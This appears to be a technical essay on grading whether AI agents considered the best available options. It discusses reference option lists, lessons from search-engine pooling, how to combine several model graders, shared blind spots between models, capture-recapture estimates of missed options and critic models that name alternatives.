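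NOHARM's procedure checks what an answer recommends, but the alternatives criterion concerns what the agent considered. A purchasing agent that weighed shop stock and rejected it for a good reason should get credit for considering it. The one change the procedure needs is for the grader to record, for each entry, whether the agent never mentioned the option, mentioned it in passing or weighed it.

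### Teams from one provider and from several

Wu and colleagues also used the lists to test whether models miss less when they work in teams. In some teams, a model revised its own answer. In others, a second model revised it, or one model combined the answers of several models. The researchers used leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and scored each team with a version of F1 that weights severe errors more than mild ones.

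Teams did not always beat the best single model. Using a team helped when a strong model did the final review, but a poor arrangement could make the result worse. With the same final reviewer and team size, reviewing another provider's answer led to scores 2.6 percentage points higher than self-review, averaged over all comparisons, but the choice of final reviewer had a larger effect.

Wu and colleagues suggest that models from different providers make partly different mistakes, which a reviewer can catch. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that errors overlap heavily between models from different developers, but a little less than between models from the same developer. Some of the gain could also come from weaker models starting with a stronger model's draft.

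The teams gave advice rather than making lists, but the result is a reason to collect options from several providers. Four of the eight models that proposed options for NOHARM came from OpenAI, and all eight date from 2025 or earlier. Doctors only merged, checked and rated the models' options, so a treatment that none of the eight proposed would be missing from the list. A newer model that recommended it would get no credit. If the agent resembles those eight models, the list will probably lack many of the options the agent misses.

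### How search-engine researchers handled incomplete lists

To test a search engine, researchers need to know which documents are relevant to each query, and for decades they have worked with incomplete lists. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) recounts that people judged every document for every query in the earliest test collections. This became impossible as collections grew, so the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of evaluations, introduced pooling. Research groups submit results from their own search engines, and the organisers pool the top results from each engine and have people judge only those documents. The organisers assume that a varied set of good engines will find most of what is relevant.

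The assumption holds only in part. *How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?* (Zobel, 1998) examined the TREC results and concluded that the comparisons between engines appeared reliable. But the pools had probably missed many relevant documents, so the recall calculated for the engines was too high. Similarly, a reference list may show a developer which of two agents considers better options and still understate how much both miss.

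Most measures of search quality treat unjudged documents as irrelevant, as *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021) explains in its account of a TREC evaluation on COVID-19 research. An engine that finds a good document outside the pool of judged documents gets no credit for it, and the document still takes up a place in the engine's ranking.

Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, tested how far this practice distorts results. They took three TREC collections and deleted more and more of the judgments at random, until only 1% remained. The usual measures did not hold up when a large share of the judgments was missing. The researchers proposed a measure called bpref, which uses only judged documents and checks whether relevant ones come before irrelevant ones. For a query with R relevant documents,

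bpref = (1/R) × Σ (1 − n_r / R)

The sum runs over the relevant documents the engine retrieved, and n_r is the number of judged irrelevant documents ranked above document r, counting only the first R of them. Suppose a query has two relevant documents and an engine returns, in order, a relevant document, an unjudged one, an irrelevant one and the other relevant one. The terms are 1 and 1 − 1/2, so bpref is 0.75, and it would be the same without the unjudged document.

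Bpref, which skips unjudged documents, gave more stable rankings than the usual measures as judgments were randomly deleted. However, random deletion affects all engines about equally. An agent's unusual idea is missing from a reference list because none of the contributors thought of it, so the gaps mostly affect agents that think differently from the contributors. Fröbe, Gienapp and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapped nDCG Estimation in the Presence of Unjudged Documents*, also note that measures which remove unjudged documents often make an engine look better than it is.

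### When the agent's option is not on the list

Suppose two purchasing agents each consider waiting, air freight and one option that isn't on the list. The first agent thinks of borrowing the parts from a sister factory, which is possible and worth 75. The second agent thinks of redesigning the product, which would take too long. The best listed option is the second supplier, worth 70.

A developer can ignore unlisted options, treat them as worthless, or send them for review. The table shows, for each rule, the estimated omission loss and the share of the agent's options that count as sound.

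| Rule | Sister factory: loss | Sister factory: sound options | Redesign: loss | Redesign: sound options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 15 | 2 of 2 | 15 | 2 of 2 |
| Penalise | 15 | 2 of 3 | 15 | 2 of 3 |
| Send for review | 0 | 3 of 3 | 20 | 2 of 3 |

Only the review distinguishes the two agents. Under the other rules, the first agent appears to have lost 15 points, although it found the best option of all. Ignoring unlisted options and penalising them give the same loss, because in both cases air freight is the best considered option with a value above zero. The two rules differ only in whether an unlisted option makes the agent's set look less sound.

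NOHARM ignores recommendations that don't match a listed option, including when it computes precision, the share of recommendations that are appropriate. Unlisted advice therefore doesn't affect a system's scores, even if it is harmful. Each case lists about 42 options, including bad ones, so unlisted harmful advice may be rare, but the scores don't measure how often it occurs.

The new option joins the list if it passes review, which is why the second agent's loss rises from 15 to 20 in the table. Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) tested a similar procedure on search engines in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*. They had GPT-4.1 judge every document any engine retrieved. Whenever they added an engine, the model judged only the documents no earlier engine had retrieved.

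To see how much pooling had distorted earlier comparisons, they removed each family of engines from the pool in turn and marked as irrelevant any document that only that family had found. This reversed the order of 19 pairs of engines across four collections. Judging the missing documents corrected all 19, but that is almost guaranteed if the standard is the ranking with every document judged. The variation between collections is more informative. One collection had ten reversals and another had none, because the engines mostly found the same documents in the second.

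A developer can run the same test on a reference option set. For each model or person that contributed, the developer removes the options nobody else proposed and scores the agents again. If removing one contributor's unique options often removes the best option, the list probably lacks other good options that one more contributor would have added. The developer can also use the overlap between contributors to make a rough estimate of how many options are missing.

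#### Who should do the review

Agents often propose the same unlisted options, so a developer can reuse earlier reviews. When Nelson and colleagues compared 62 set-ups of a news search tool at JPMorganChase, they could reuse 65% to 80% of the judgments, which cut the cost by a factor of up to 4.9. A developer also needs to review only the options that might beat the best one the agent is known to have considered, because the others couldn't affect the score.

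The evidence on whether a model can do this is mixed. Upadhyay, Kamalloo and Lin (2024), in *LLMs Can Patch Up Missing Relevance Judgments in Evaluation*, removed relevant documents from the judgments at random and had language models fill the gaps. With only 10% of the judgments left, the results still correlated with the originals at 0.92 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But Abbasiantaeb (2024), in *Can We Use Large Language Models to Fill Relevance Judgment Holes?*, found that new engines gained or lost a great deal depending on which model filled the gaps, especially when the gaps were larger. That test used conversational search, where answers vary more and leave larger gaps. Random gaps may also be an easier test than the gaps left by a new kind of engine.

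Options are probably harder to review than documents. A model can tell from the text whether a document answers a query, but it can't tell from the agent's record whether the sister factory would lend the parts. Individual mistakes also matter more. When Nelson and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one collection, the two models disagreed on 27% of the documents, yet their rankings of the engines correlated at 0.89 because many small errors cancelled out. The omission loss depends on only one or two options per decision, so an error in either directly affects the score. It would be sensible for a model to discard options that plainly break a rule and for a person to check any that would become the best on the list.

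#### Scores that survive a longer list

Earlier scores go out of date as reviewers add options, but the differences between agents' average omission losses stay the same if the reviewers had already valued every option that any agent considered. For each decision, the loss is m − b, where m is the value of the best option on the list and b is the value of the best option the agent considered. If somebody adds a better option that no agent considered, m rises by the same amount for every agent, so all the average losses rise equally.

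The percentage score, which measures the share of the possible improvement over doing nothing that the agent captured, doesn't have this property. In the following example, the best known option in each of two decisions is worth 20 points more than doing nothing. A reviewer then finds an option in the first decision that is worth 40 points more than doing nothing.

| | Gain in decision 1 | Gain in decision 2 | Average loss, before and after | Average share captured, before and after |
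|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent P | 20 | 5 | 7.5, then 17.5 | 62.5%, then 37.5% |
| Agent Q | 10 | 14 | 8, then 18 | 60%, then 47.5% |

Neither agent has changed, but Q overtakes P on the percentage score because the new option gives the first decision less weight. P stays half a point ahead on average loss. A developer who expects the list to grow should therefore compare agents by their losses.

### When the grader disagrees with the list

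A grader may also fail to follow the list it receives. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) told 13 model judges to mark answers to questions according to a reference answer. In some cases they replaced the correct reference with a false one. For a question about the best goalkeeper, for example, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Jens Lehmann or with someone unconnected with football. A judge that followed the instructions would then accept an answer that matched the false reference and reject the correct answer. Half of the answers matched the reference they were given with, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

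On science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the correct reference was replaced with an unrelated false one, and from 99.1% to 77.1% when the false replacement was plausible. The judges' most common error was rejecting answers that matched the reference they were given. The drop nearly disappeared when the replacement agreed with the judge's prior beliefs, so the judges could follow the grading procedure itself. The drop was larger for well-known names and for facts that never change.

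Newer models did much better. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four question sets, and a version of Qwen-3 that reasons before answering lost far less than the version that doesn't. Larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones of the same family. Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's drop on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2.

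The references in this experiment were false, so a judge that resisted them was in a sense right. Krumdick and colleagues showed how much a correct human-written reference helps. But the most helpful entries on a list are those the grader would not have thought of, and some of these will look wrong to it. For example, a grader might believe that a manufacturer never takes parts back from its shops. If the developer asks it for an overall mark, it may pass an agent that failed to consider shop stock, even though shop stock is rated above air freight on the list.

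The developer can avoid most of this by asking the grader only whether the record mentions each entry, and having a program look up the values. The grader's opinion of shop stock then has little influence on the score. The grader should still be able to report that an entry looks wrong, since it will sometimes be right. For example, the list may say that the second supplier can deliver in two weeks when that supplier has since closed. *Judging Against the Reference* covers only questions with one short answer, and nobody seems to have run the same test with lists of options.

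### Guidance from experts, lists from models

Doctors made 12,747 ratings for NOHARM. At one minute each, which is probably an underestimate, the ratings would have taken about 212 hours, or just over two hours per case, not counting the time spent choosing cases and merging options. Few purchasing departments would spend that long rating the options for one late shipment.

In *FinAutoRubric*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this work for experts in financial research. Experts write general guidance once, such as what counts as evidence and how to do calculations. Models then draft criteria for 200 common tasks, which the experts only screen. For each new question, a writer model (GPT-5.6 Sol) matches the question to a task, looks up the facts and works out the values a correct answer should contain. A reviewer model from another company (Claude Opus 5) reopens each source and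 repeats each calculation. Fixed rules check the resulting list of criteria, and a person steps in when the models can't produce one that passes.

The researchers compared their system's output with rubrics that experts had written for three existing benchmarks. The system reproduced 60.8%, 40.7% and 80.8% of the experts' criteria with the correct values, while the best of the simpler generators reproduced 32.5%, 32.9% and 46.4%. On the first benchmark, removing the reviews reduced coverage the most, from 60.8% to 41.9%. Removing the bank of common tasks reduced it only to 56.0%.

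When a criterion counted as covered if its topic matched, regardless of the value, two of the simpler generators did better than *FinAutoRubric* on every benchmark, but one of them agreed least with the experts' scores. A criterion such as "calculate the company's debt ratio", with no ratio given, can't separate a right answer from a wrong one. A reference option such as "consider other suppliers" has the same defect. To compute a loss, the grader needs to know that a particular supplier could deliver in time and what that would have been worth.

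Three analysts who work for the company that built the system also compared 45 pairs of rubrics without knowing which were generated, and each preferred the generated ones overall. The experts' rubrics also contain mistakes on questions like these, so a coverage of 60.8% doesn't mean that the rest of the generated rubric is wrong.

For purchasing, experts could write general options for handling late shipments, such as looking for stock elsewhere in the company or for another supplier of the part. A model would fill in the details from the current stock records and supplier list, and a second model would check them. Managers' comments on past decisions may already contain some of this guidance. Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, turned reviewers' comments on documents into reusable criteria, which helped a model predict what reviewers would say about new documents.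 However, managers' comments would cover only the options that a manager had noticed.

### Ageing and leakage

Some parts of an option list go out of date faster than others. Stock levels change daily and contracts perhaps once a year, but the advice to look for stock elsewhere in the company may stay useful for decades. A developer should therefore store the conditions for each option and recalculate its value for each decision. *FinAutoRubric* gives each rubric an information cutoff, the latest date of information an answer may use, and can produce a new version for a later date without further expert work. To grade an old decision, the grader needs the list as it was when the decision was made.

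A list also goes out of date when the agent gets new permissions or tools. If the company lets its agent place orders with a 3D-printing service, the agent has a new option for every late shipment, and older lists won't include it. The agent may well use that option before anyone updates the list, which is another reason to review unlisted options rather than ignore them.

A published list can end up in the training data of the models it is meant to test. Wu and colleagues released 30% of their cases and kept 70% private. To see what leakage would look like, they gave one model the published cases and answers in its prompt and trained another on them. Both scored almost perfectly on the published cases but not on the private ones. None of the systems they evaluated showed this pattern, and scores on the two sets correlated at 0.95. Comparing the two scores can reveal that a model has memorised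 the published cases, but not if the private ones have leaked too.

An agent with access to the web or to company files could also find the list while it works. *FinAutoRubric* faced this risk with the models that write the rubrics, which might have copied the experts' versions. The study blocked two websites that host benchmark data, but the models' search tool ran on the provider's servers and bypassed the block, so the study also scanned every record of the models' work for signs of copying. A purchasing department should keep its list where the agent can't open it. Even then, an agent trained on scores from the list may learn the entries without seeing them.

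### Which decisions justify a list

A list saves expert time if a developer uses it often enough. Suppose an expert needs B hours to build the list and u hours to update it for each decision, and would need e hours to review each decision without it. The list saves time overall after more than B / (e − u) decisions. If building it takes ten hours, updating it takes 0.2 hours and a review takes one hour, the list has saved time overall by the thirteenth decision.

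A fixed test reaches that number easily, because many agents face the same decision. Wu and colleagues used their 100 lists to score 45 language models, four medical search tools and 606 answers from doctors. They also wrote ten variants of each case, changing details that did not affect the right advice, so they could use each list eleven times per system.

In everyday use, the facts differ each time, so a list can be reused only if the same kind of decision recurs. Late shipments, refund requests and server failures come up constantly and have similar options each time, so a list for them can consist mostly of general entries with conditions for when they apply. A company that buys a competitor or responds to an unusual lawsuit may never face quite the same choice again, and much of a list made for one such decision would be useless for the next.

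High stakes can justify writing a list of options for a single decision, but the agent should then get the list before it chooses, when the list can still improve the outcome. The same is true of routine decisions once a good list exists. A developer has reason to withhold a list mainly in tests of how well the agent thinks of options by itself, which matters because the agent will also face decisions that have no list.

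## Several graders instead of one

Most everyday decisions will never have a reference option set, but a developer can easily ask several graders about the same decision. How much this helps depends on how the developer combines their answers. Majority voting, the usual method, can make three graders worse than one at detecting missed options.

### Pool the nominations, then vote

Suppose each of three graders has a 20% chance of naming the second supplier, which the purchasing agent missed. If the developer accepts every option that anyone names, the group fails only when all three graders miss it. If their omissions are independent, that happens with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, so the group detects the option 48.8% of the time. If two of the three have to name it, the probability is

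3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

The group then detects the option 10.4% of the time, about half as often as one grader alone. If the three graders share all their blind spots, either all of them name the option or none do, so the group detects it 20% of the time under both rules.

Adding graders widens the difference between pooling and majority rule. With nine independent graders, pooling detects the option 86.6% of the time and a majority rule 2.0%. The Condorcet jury theorem, an 18th-century result that supporters of panels often cite, doesn't apply here. It says that a majority of independent voters becomes more reliable as the group grows if each voter is right more than half the time, but a grader with a conditional detection rate of 20% is wrong four times out of five.

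A majority rule also counts a grader's silence as a vote against an option. A grader that does not mention the second supplier usually has not evaluated that option, because it never came up with it. Once one grader has named an option, the others can assess it, and they are more likely to be right than wrong. The developer should therefore pool the options the graders name and have every grader vote on whether each one was available and worth considering.

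Pooling also collects bad ideas. Suppose each grader names one unsound option per decision, such as redesigning the product, and no two graders name the same one. Suppose also that a grader who is shown an option judges it correctly 80% of the time, independently of the other graders. The table compares several rules under these assumptions.

| Rule | Finds and accepts the missed option | Fails a sound decision |
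|---|---|---|
| One grader nominates and judges | 16.0% | 20.0% |
| Two of three must name an option, and two must accept it | 9.3% | 0% |
| Three pool, and every nomination counts | 48.8% | 100% |
| Three pool, and each judges only its own nominations | 40.7% | 48.8% |
| Three pool, and two must accept an option | 43.7% | 28.1% |
| Three pool, and all must accept an option | 25.0% | 2.4% |

A majority vote on the pooled options keeps most of the detections (0.488 × 0.896 = 43.7%), but it fails more sound decisions than a single grader does. Requiring all three graders to accept an option detects more than the single grader and fails fewer sound decisions. A developer who uses the score to choose decisions for human review might prefer the majority vote, while one who penalises agents automatically might prefer unanimity.

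More nominators require a stricter vote, because each one adds unsound options. With nine nominators and three voters, a majority vote finds the missed option 77.6% of the time but fails 62.8% of sound decisions. A unanimous vote finds the missed option 44.3% of the time and fails 7.0% of sound decisions. The developer should also average the voters' estimates of an option's value, because using the most favourable estimate would overstate that value and produce false losses, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

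### How far models share blind spots

Real graders fall between full independence and identical blind spots. Suppose half of the missed options are ones that no model would ever name, and each grader independently has a 40% chance of naming each of the others. Each grader's detection rate is still 20%, but three graders together detect 39.2% of the missed options, and no number of graders can detect more than 50%.

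A simulation by Kim and colleagues illustrates this limit. They had 20 language models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions, then simulated a labour market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, an applicant would have a 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, chance of getting no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got none. An applicant needs only one firm to offer an interview, just as a missed option needs only one grader to name it. Some of the rejected applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, though, so the models' agreement is not all error.

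*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* supports Kim and colleagues' finding that more accurate models share more errors. It measures similarity with a score that removes the agreement one would expect from accuracy alone:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two independent models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree 65.3% of the time. If they instead agree 80% of the time, κ is 0.42. The full version of κ uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in the same group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions raised it only slightly, so difficulty does not explain much of the trend.

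Two studies from 2026 converted such correlations into a number of independent judges. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. Hossain and colleagues had models pick the better of two responses.

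| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Independent judges it is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six frontier models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues: the same six and five small open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

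The three frontier models were right about 92% of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In Kohli's main test, the panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although a developer would need an answer key to know which member that was. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. So when graders all agree that an option was worth weighing, their agreement is much weaker evidence than the table of rules implies.

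In all of these tests, models chose between answers they were given, which is more like voting on options than naming them. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied open-ended requests, such as asking for a metaphor about time. They collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 requests and measured how similar the responses were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. Responses from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. They warn that a group of models may therefore lack real variety.

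Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request resemble each other because they share a topic and a format. They compared answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how similar human answers are.

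Counting ideas is more informative for a grader than measuring similarity. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the 750 responses used a river. The responses contained 37 different comparisons, but 26 appeared only in responses that offered several metaphors. If graders behave the same way, asking for the single best missing option would mostly produce the obvious one, and a less common idea such as shop stock would be more likely to appear in a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) supports asking for lists. In its tests of open models, asking for all the answers in one prompt produced the most varied set.

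### Resampling, new prompts, other models and people

The simplest way to get more nominations is to run the same grader again. This helps with options that the grader names occasionally. If a grader has a 20% chance of naming the second supplier in each run, ten runs find it 89% of the time. But a detection rate of 20% could also mean that the grader always names the same fifth of the missed options and never names the rest, in which case ten runs find no more options than one run does.

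Gains that seem to come from variety can come from repetition. *More Programs or More Rolls?* (2026) tested different programs for getting a model to solve maths problems. Of the problems, 99.2% were solved by at least one program, compared with 95.1% by the best single program. In a follow-up with a smaller panel, the estimated gain from always choosing the right program was 2.33 percentage points. Nine copies of one program produced an estimated gain of 2.16 points, so random variation between runs could explain nearly all of the 2.33-point gain. A developer who compares three different graders with one should therefore also compare them with three runs of that one.

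Some evidence suggests that generating more ideas helps. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) measured how close each of 200 human product ideas was to the nearest idea from GPT-4o. The match improved steadily as the model's pool grew from 100 ideas to 1,000. Some improvement was inevitable, because adding ideas can't make the nearest one more distant. Two ideas may also be worded similarly but differ in a way that matters to a purchasing department, such as replacing a supplier versus splitting an order between two. In the due-diligence study, more criteria from the same search methods had added very little.

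#### Different prompts and roles

A developer can also vary the instructions, such as by telling one grader to think like a warehouse manager and another like a salesperson. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a large effect from combining such personas with step-by-step reasoning. By one measure, the share of unique concepts among GPT-5.6 Sol's ideas was 36.6% with the default prompt and 100% with the personas. Another measure rose only from 7.6 to 10.1, and the researchers caution that the measures capture different aspects of diversity. The 100% means that no two ideas were similar enough to count as one, but some could still have been useless.

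Schaeffer and colleagues found a smaller effect when they counted ideas. They tried five rewordings of the prompt, including one that asked the model to write as a poet known for startling images. The strongest rewordings reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable responses from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight, rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, but this change was not statistically significant. The models spread their answers more evenly over ideas they were already producing.

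*Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) uses a more systematic method, in which a model first maps the possible kinds of idea and separate runs then explore different regions of the map. For the late shipment, the regions could be parts elsewhere in the company, parts from outside, changes to what customers receive and changes to the production schedule. A run that has to find parts elsewhere in the company is quite likely to suggest shop stock. But every run depends on the same map, so if the map leaves out a region, none of the runs will explore it.

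Changing the prompts does little to make the judges' votes more independent. When Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the labels or made the models' output more random, the nine judges were still equivalent to between 2.15 and 2.18 independent ones. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the figure to 1.94. Different roles may still be worth trying for nominators, but a developer shouldn't count three roles played by one model as three independent votes.

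#### Models from other providers

NOHARM's mixed-provider teams did slightly better than teams from one provider, but the 2026 studies of judges support Kim and colleagues' conclusion that using models from different developers removes few shared errors. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the average error correlation was 0.42 between frontier models from different providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families, and keeping only the best model from each family lowered the number of independent judges from 2.2 to 1.9.

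Mixing strong and weak models made more difference. The errors of frontier models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. This gives some support for using small models to nominate alternatives and stronger ones to check them. But a weak model choosing between two answers is often right by luck, which makes its errors look independent, and it can't name a second supplier by the same kind of luck.

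Small models are less clearly useful as voters. On one dataset, a majority vote of the three strongest models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel of eleven. On another dataset about which responses were safer, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%. The developer can choose voters by their accuracy on options that people have already rated.

Accuracy and list length are poor guides to choosing nominators. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* tested 18 open models and found that none covered the range of good answers best on every question. As with a single grader, a nominator with high recall may still add nothing new, so the developer should count the good options it names that the others missed.

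#### People

People probably have some ideas that current models rarely produce. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compared responses from people and models on three open-ended tasks. Models covered less of the range of people's responses than a sample of other people did. Adding more models to the pool helped less and less, and the combined pool still covered less than the human sample. Raising the models' randomness widened their coverage, but some of the extra responses were unlike anything people had written.

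Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, about twice the figure for his nine models. This comparison favours people because the answer key is the majority view of the same group, so a mistake most of them share counts as correct.

One experienced buyer who spends ten minutes on a decision may add more to the pool than several extra models, though nobody seems to have tested this for missed options. The buyer should write down options before seeing the models' list, since the experiments with pruned fault trees suggest that a list that looks complete discourages further thought. The developer also has to make sure the ideas are the buyer's own. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors through crowdsourcing and dropped the results because they suspected language models had written most of them.

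### Filling gaps from discarded drafts

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, apply pooling to grading criteria. In their main tests, GPT-5.1 writes five draft rubrics for the same task in separate runs. Another model then uses each criterion to mark sample responses from a stronger and a weaker model. The system computes

edge(c) = pass rate of the stronger model − pass rate of the weaker model

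for each criterion c, and keeps the draft with the highest average edge. In the gap-filling step, a model goes through the other four drafts and adds any criteria that the chosen draft does not already cover. It ignores criteria that every sample response passes, and those that the weaker model always passes and the stronger one always fails.

Further steps add criteria based on the task's explicit requirements and on flaws and omissions found in newly written responses. A final step removes criteria that have an edge below −0.10 or that an evasive or weak answer could satisfy.

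To test the generated rubric, the researchers used it and an expert-written rubric to rank responses from eight other models, then computed the correlation between the rankings. Averaged over four benchmarks, the correlation was 0.364 for the chosen draft. Pooling five drafts by one model to fill gaps added about three criteria to the original 21 but left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.362. It reached 0.408 by the end of the first round, and criteria based on deliberately bad responses produced the largest single gain. The researchers report that every step, including pooling, helped on at least one benchmark.

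The test may undervalue gap filling. If all eight models fail a new criterion, their ranking stays the same, even if the criterion describes something important that they all overlooked. For the alternatives criterion, this would happen if no agent thought of the second supplier, even though a grader that named it would have found exactly what the developer wants to know.

The edge is also a doubtful guide to which options to keep. An option that no agent considers has an edge of zero, so it survives the removal step. But a draft with many such options has a low average edge and is less likely to be chosen. If weaker agents think of shop stock more often than stronger ones do, its edge is negative and the system may delete it. A developer who is collecting options doesn't need to choose one draft and can more simply combine all five lists, merge the duplicates and let the voters assess each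 option.

### Estimating what nobody named

The overlap between graders' lists can also give a rough estimate of how many options they all missed. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark one catch, release it and count the marked fish in the next catch.

Suppose one grader lists 12 sound options, another lists 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The second grader found 8 of the first grader's 12 options, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the options that exist, its 10 options imply a total of 15:

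N̂ = 12 × 10 / 8 = 15

The two lists contain 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different options, so the estimate is that one remains unseen.

Software engineers use the same reasoning when several inspectors look for defects in a document or program. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) describes how it helps a team decide whether to stop inspecting. If many of the defects were each found by only one inspector, many more probably remain. If the inspectors mostly found the same defects, that suggests few remain. The paper gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates, so two graders are probably too few. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) applies such estimates to reports from crowds of software testers. It distinguishes estimation models by whether they assume that some bugs are harder to find than others and whether they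 assume that some testers are better at finding them.

Both kinds of difference matter for options. The overlap between two graders' lists can't reveal good options that neither grader would ever name. If there were another 15 of these, the lists would not change, and the estimate would still be 15 when the true total is 30.

The estimate is also too low when some options are only harder to think of. Say that option i has a probability pᵢ of appearing on each list, independently for the two graders. Each list then has Σpᵢ options on average, and the lists share Σpᵢ², so the estimate is roughly

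N̂ ≈ (Σpᵢ)² / Σpᵢ²

This ratio is never higher than the true number of options that graders have any chance of naming, and equals it only if all of them are equally easy to name. If each grader names each of 10 obvious options 80% of the time and each of 20 obscure ones 10% of the time, their lists average 10 options and share an average of 6.6. The ratio is then about 15, half the true number of 30. It is too low because the graders agree on the obvious options, which makes their lists look more complete than they are.

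The opposite error occurs if the graders search in different places. If one searches the stock records and the other the supplier list, they might each find seven options, with only one in common. The formula then estimates that there are 49 options, even if the 13 they found are the only ones. Variety among the graders can therefore make this estimate useless, even though it improves the pool. The developer can avoid this by having each grader search all the records before comparing their lists.

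Careless merging also causes errors. If the developer misses two of the eight shared options because the graders worded them differently, the estimate rises from 15 to 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Unsound options also raise the estimate, because graders tend to invent different ones. Three on each list would raise it to 15 × 13 / 8, or about 24. The count should therefore include only options that the voters have accepted.

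*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies a related method to repeated samples from language models. It uses Anne Chao's 1984 estimator, which in its standard form estimates the number of unseen items as f₁² / (2f₂), where f₁ is the number of items that appear once and f₂ is the number that appear twice. If five runs of a grader produce 14 options, four of which appear in only one run and four in exactly two, the estimate is 16 / 8 = 2 unseen options. The paper notes that the estimate tends to be too low and covers only what the same sampling process could still produce. For a single grader, it therefore indicates whether more runs would help, but not whether another model or a buyer would think of something new.

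None of these estimates measures how good the unseen options are, and an obscure option can be the best one, as the trolley idea was in the parking study. A low estimate therefore doesn't justify giving the agent full marks. A high estimate is a good reason to collect more nominations once the developer has ruled out bad merging and divided searches.

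## Critics and search tools that name missing options

Asking several graders produces more suggested alternatives, but a developer can also give one model, the critic, the job of finding options the agent missed. The critic earns a reward for naming an available option that beats the agent's choice. The agent replies, and the grader judges only the option the critic named. The grader doesn't have to think of an alternative, such as a second supplier, but it still has to judge it well.

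### One option at a time

The critic receives the supplier's message, the stock records, the contracts, the agent's permissions and the agent's record. It has to name a particular supplier, because "consider other suppliers" would be too vague to judge. It also has to cite the documents showing that this supplier makes the part and that the agent may split orders, and estimate what the option would have been worth.

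The agent can answer that it did weigh the option, that a contract forbids it, or that the critic left out a drawback. If the agent claims to have weighed the option, the grader should check the record, because reasons the agent thinks of afterwards don't show that it considered the option at the time. Those reasons may still show that missing the option did no harm.

The grader then decides whether the named option x was available and how much better it was than a, the best option the agent considered. The estimated omission loss is

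L̂ = max(0, v(x) − v(a))

For the second supplier, this is 15 points. If the grader is right about x, the true loss is at least that large. The grader could not confirm from any document that the agent missed nothing, but it may be able to settle a claim about one supplier with a price list and a contract.

If the grader accepts the option, the developer can run another round in which the critic has to name an option better than the second supplier. The grader values only one option per round, which avoids the invented losses that arise when it picks the highest of thirty rough estimates from a long list. However, the critic still chooses which option to name. If the critic and the grader are copies of the same model, they will tend to overrate the same options, and some of the invented loss will return.

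### What to reward

Suppose the critic earns 1 when the grader accepts its option, loses p when the grader rejects it, and earns nothing if it stays silent. If the critic puts the chance of acceptance at q, naming the option is worth

q − p(1 − q)

This is positive only when q is above p / (1 + p). Without a penalty, the critic should always name something, however weak. With a penalty of 1, it should name something only when its confidence is above 50%, and with a penalty of 3, only when its confidence is above 75%.

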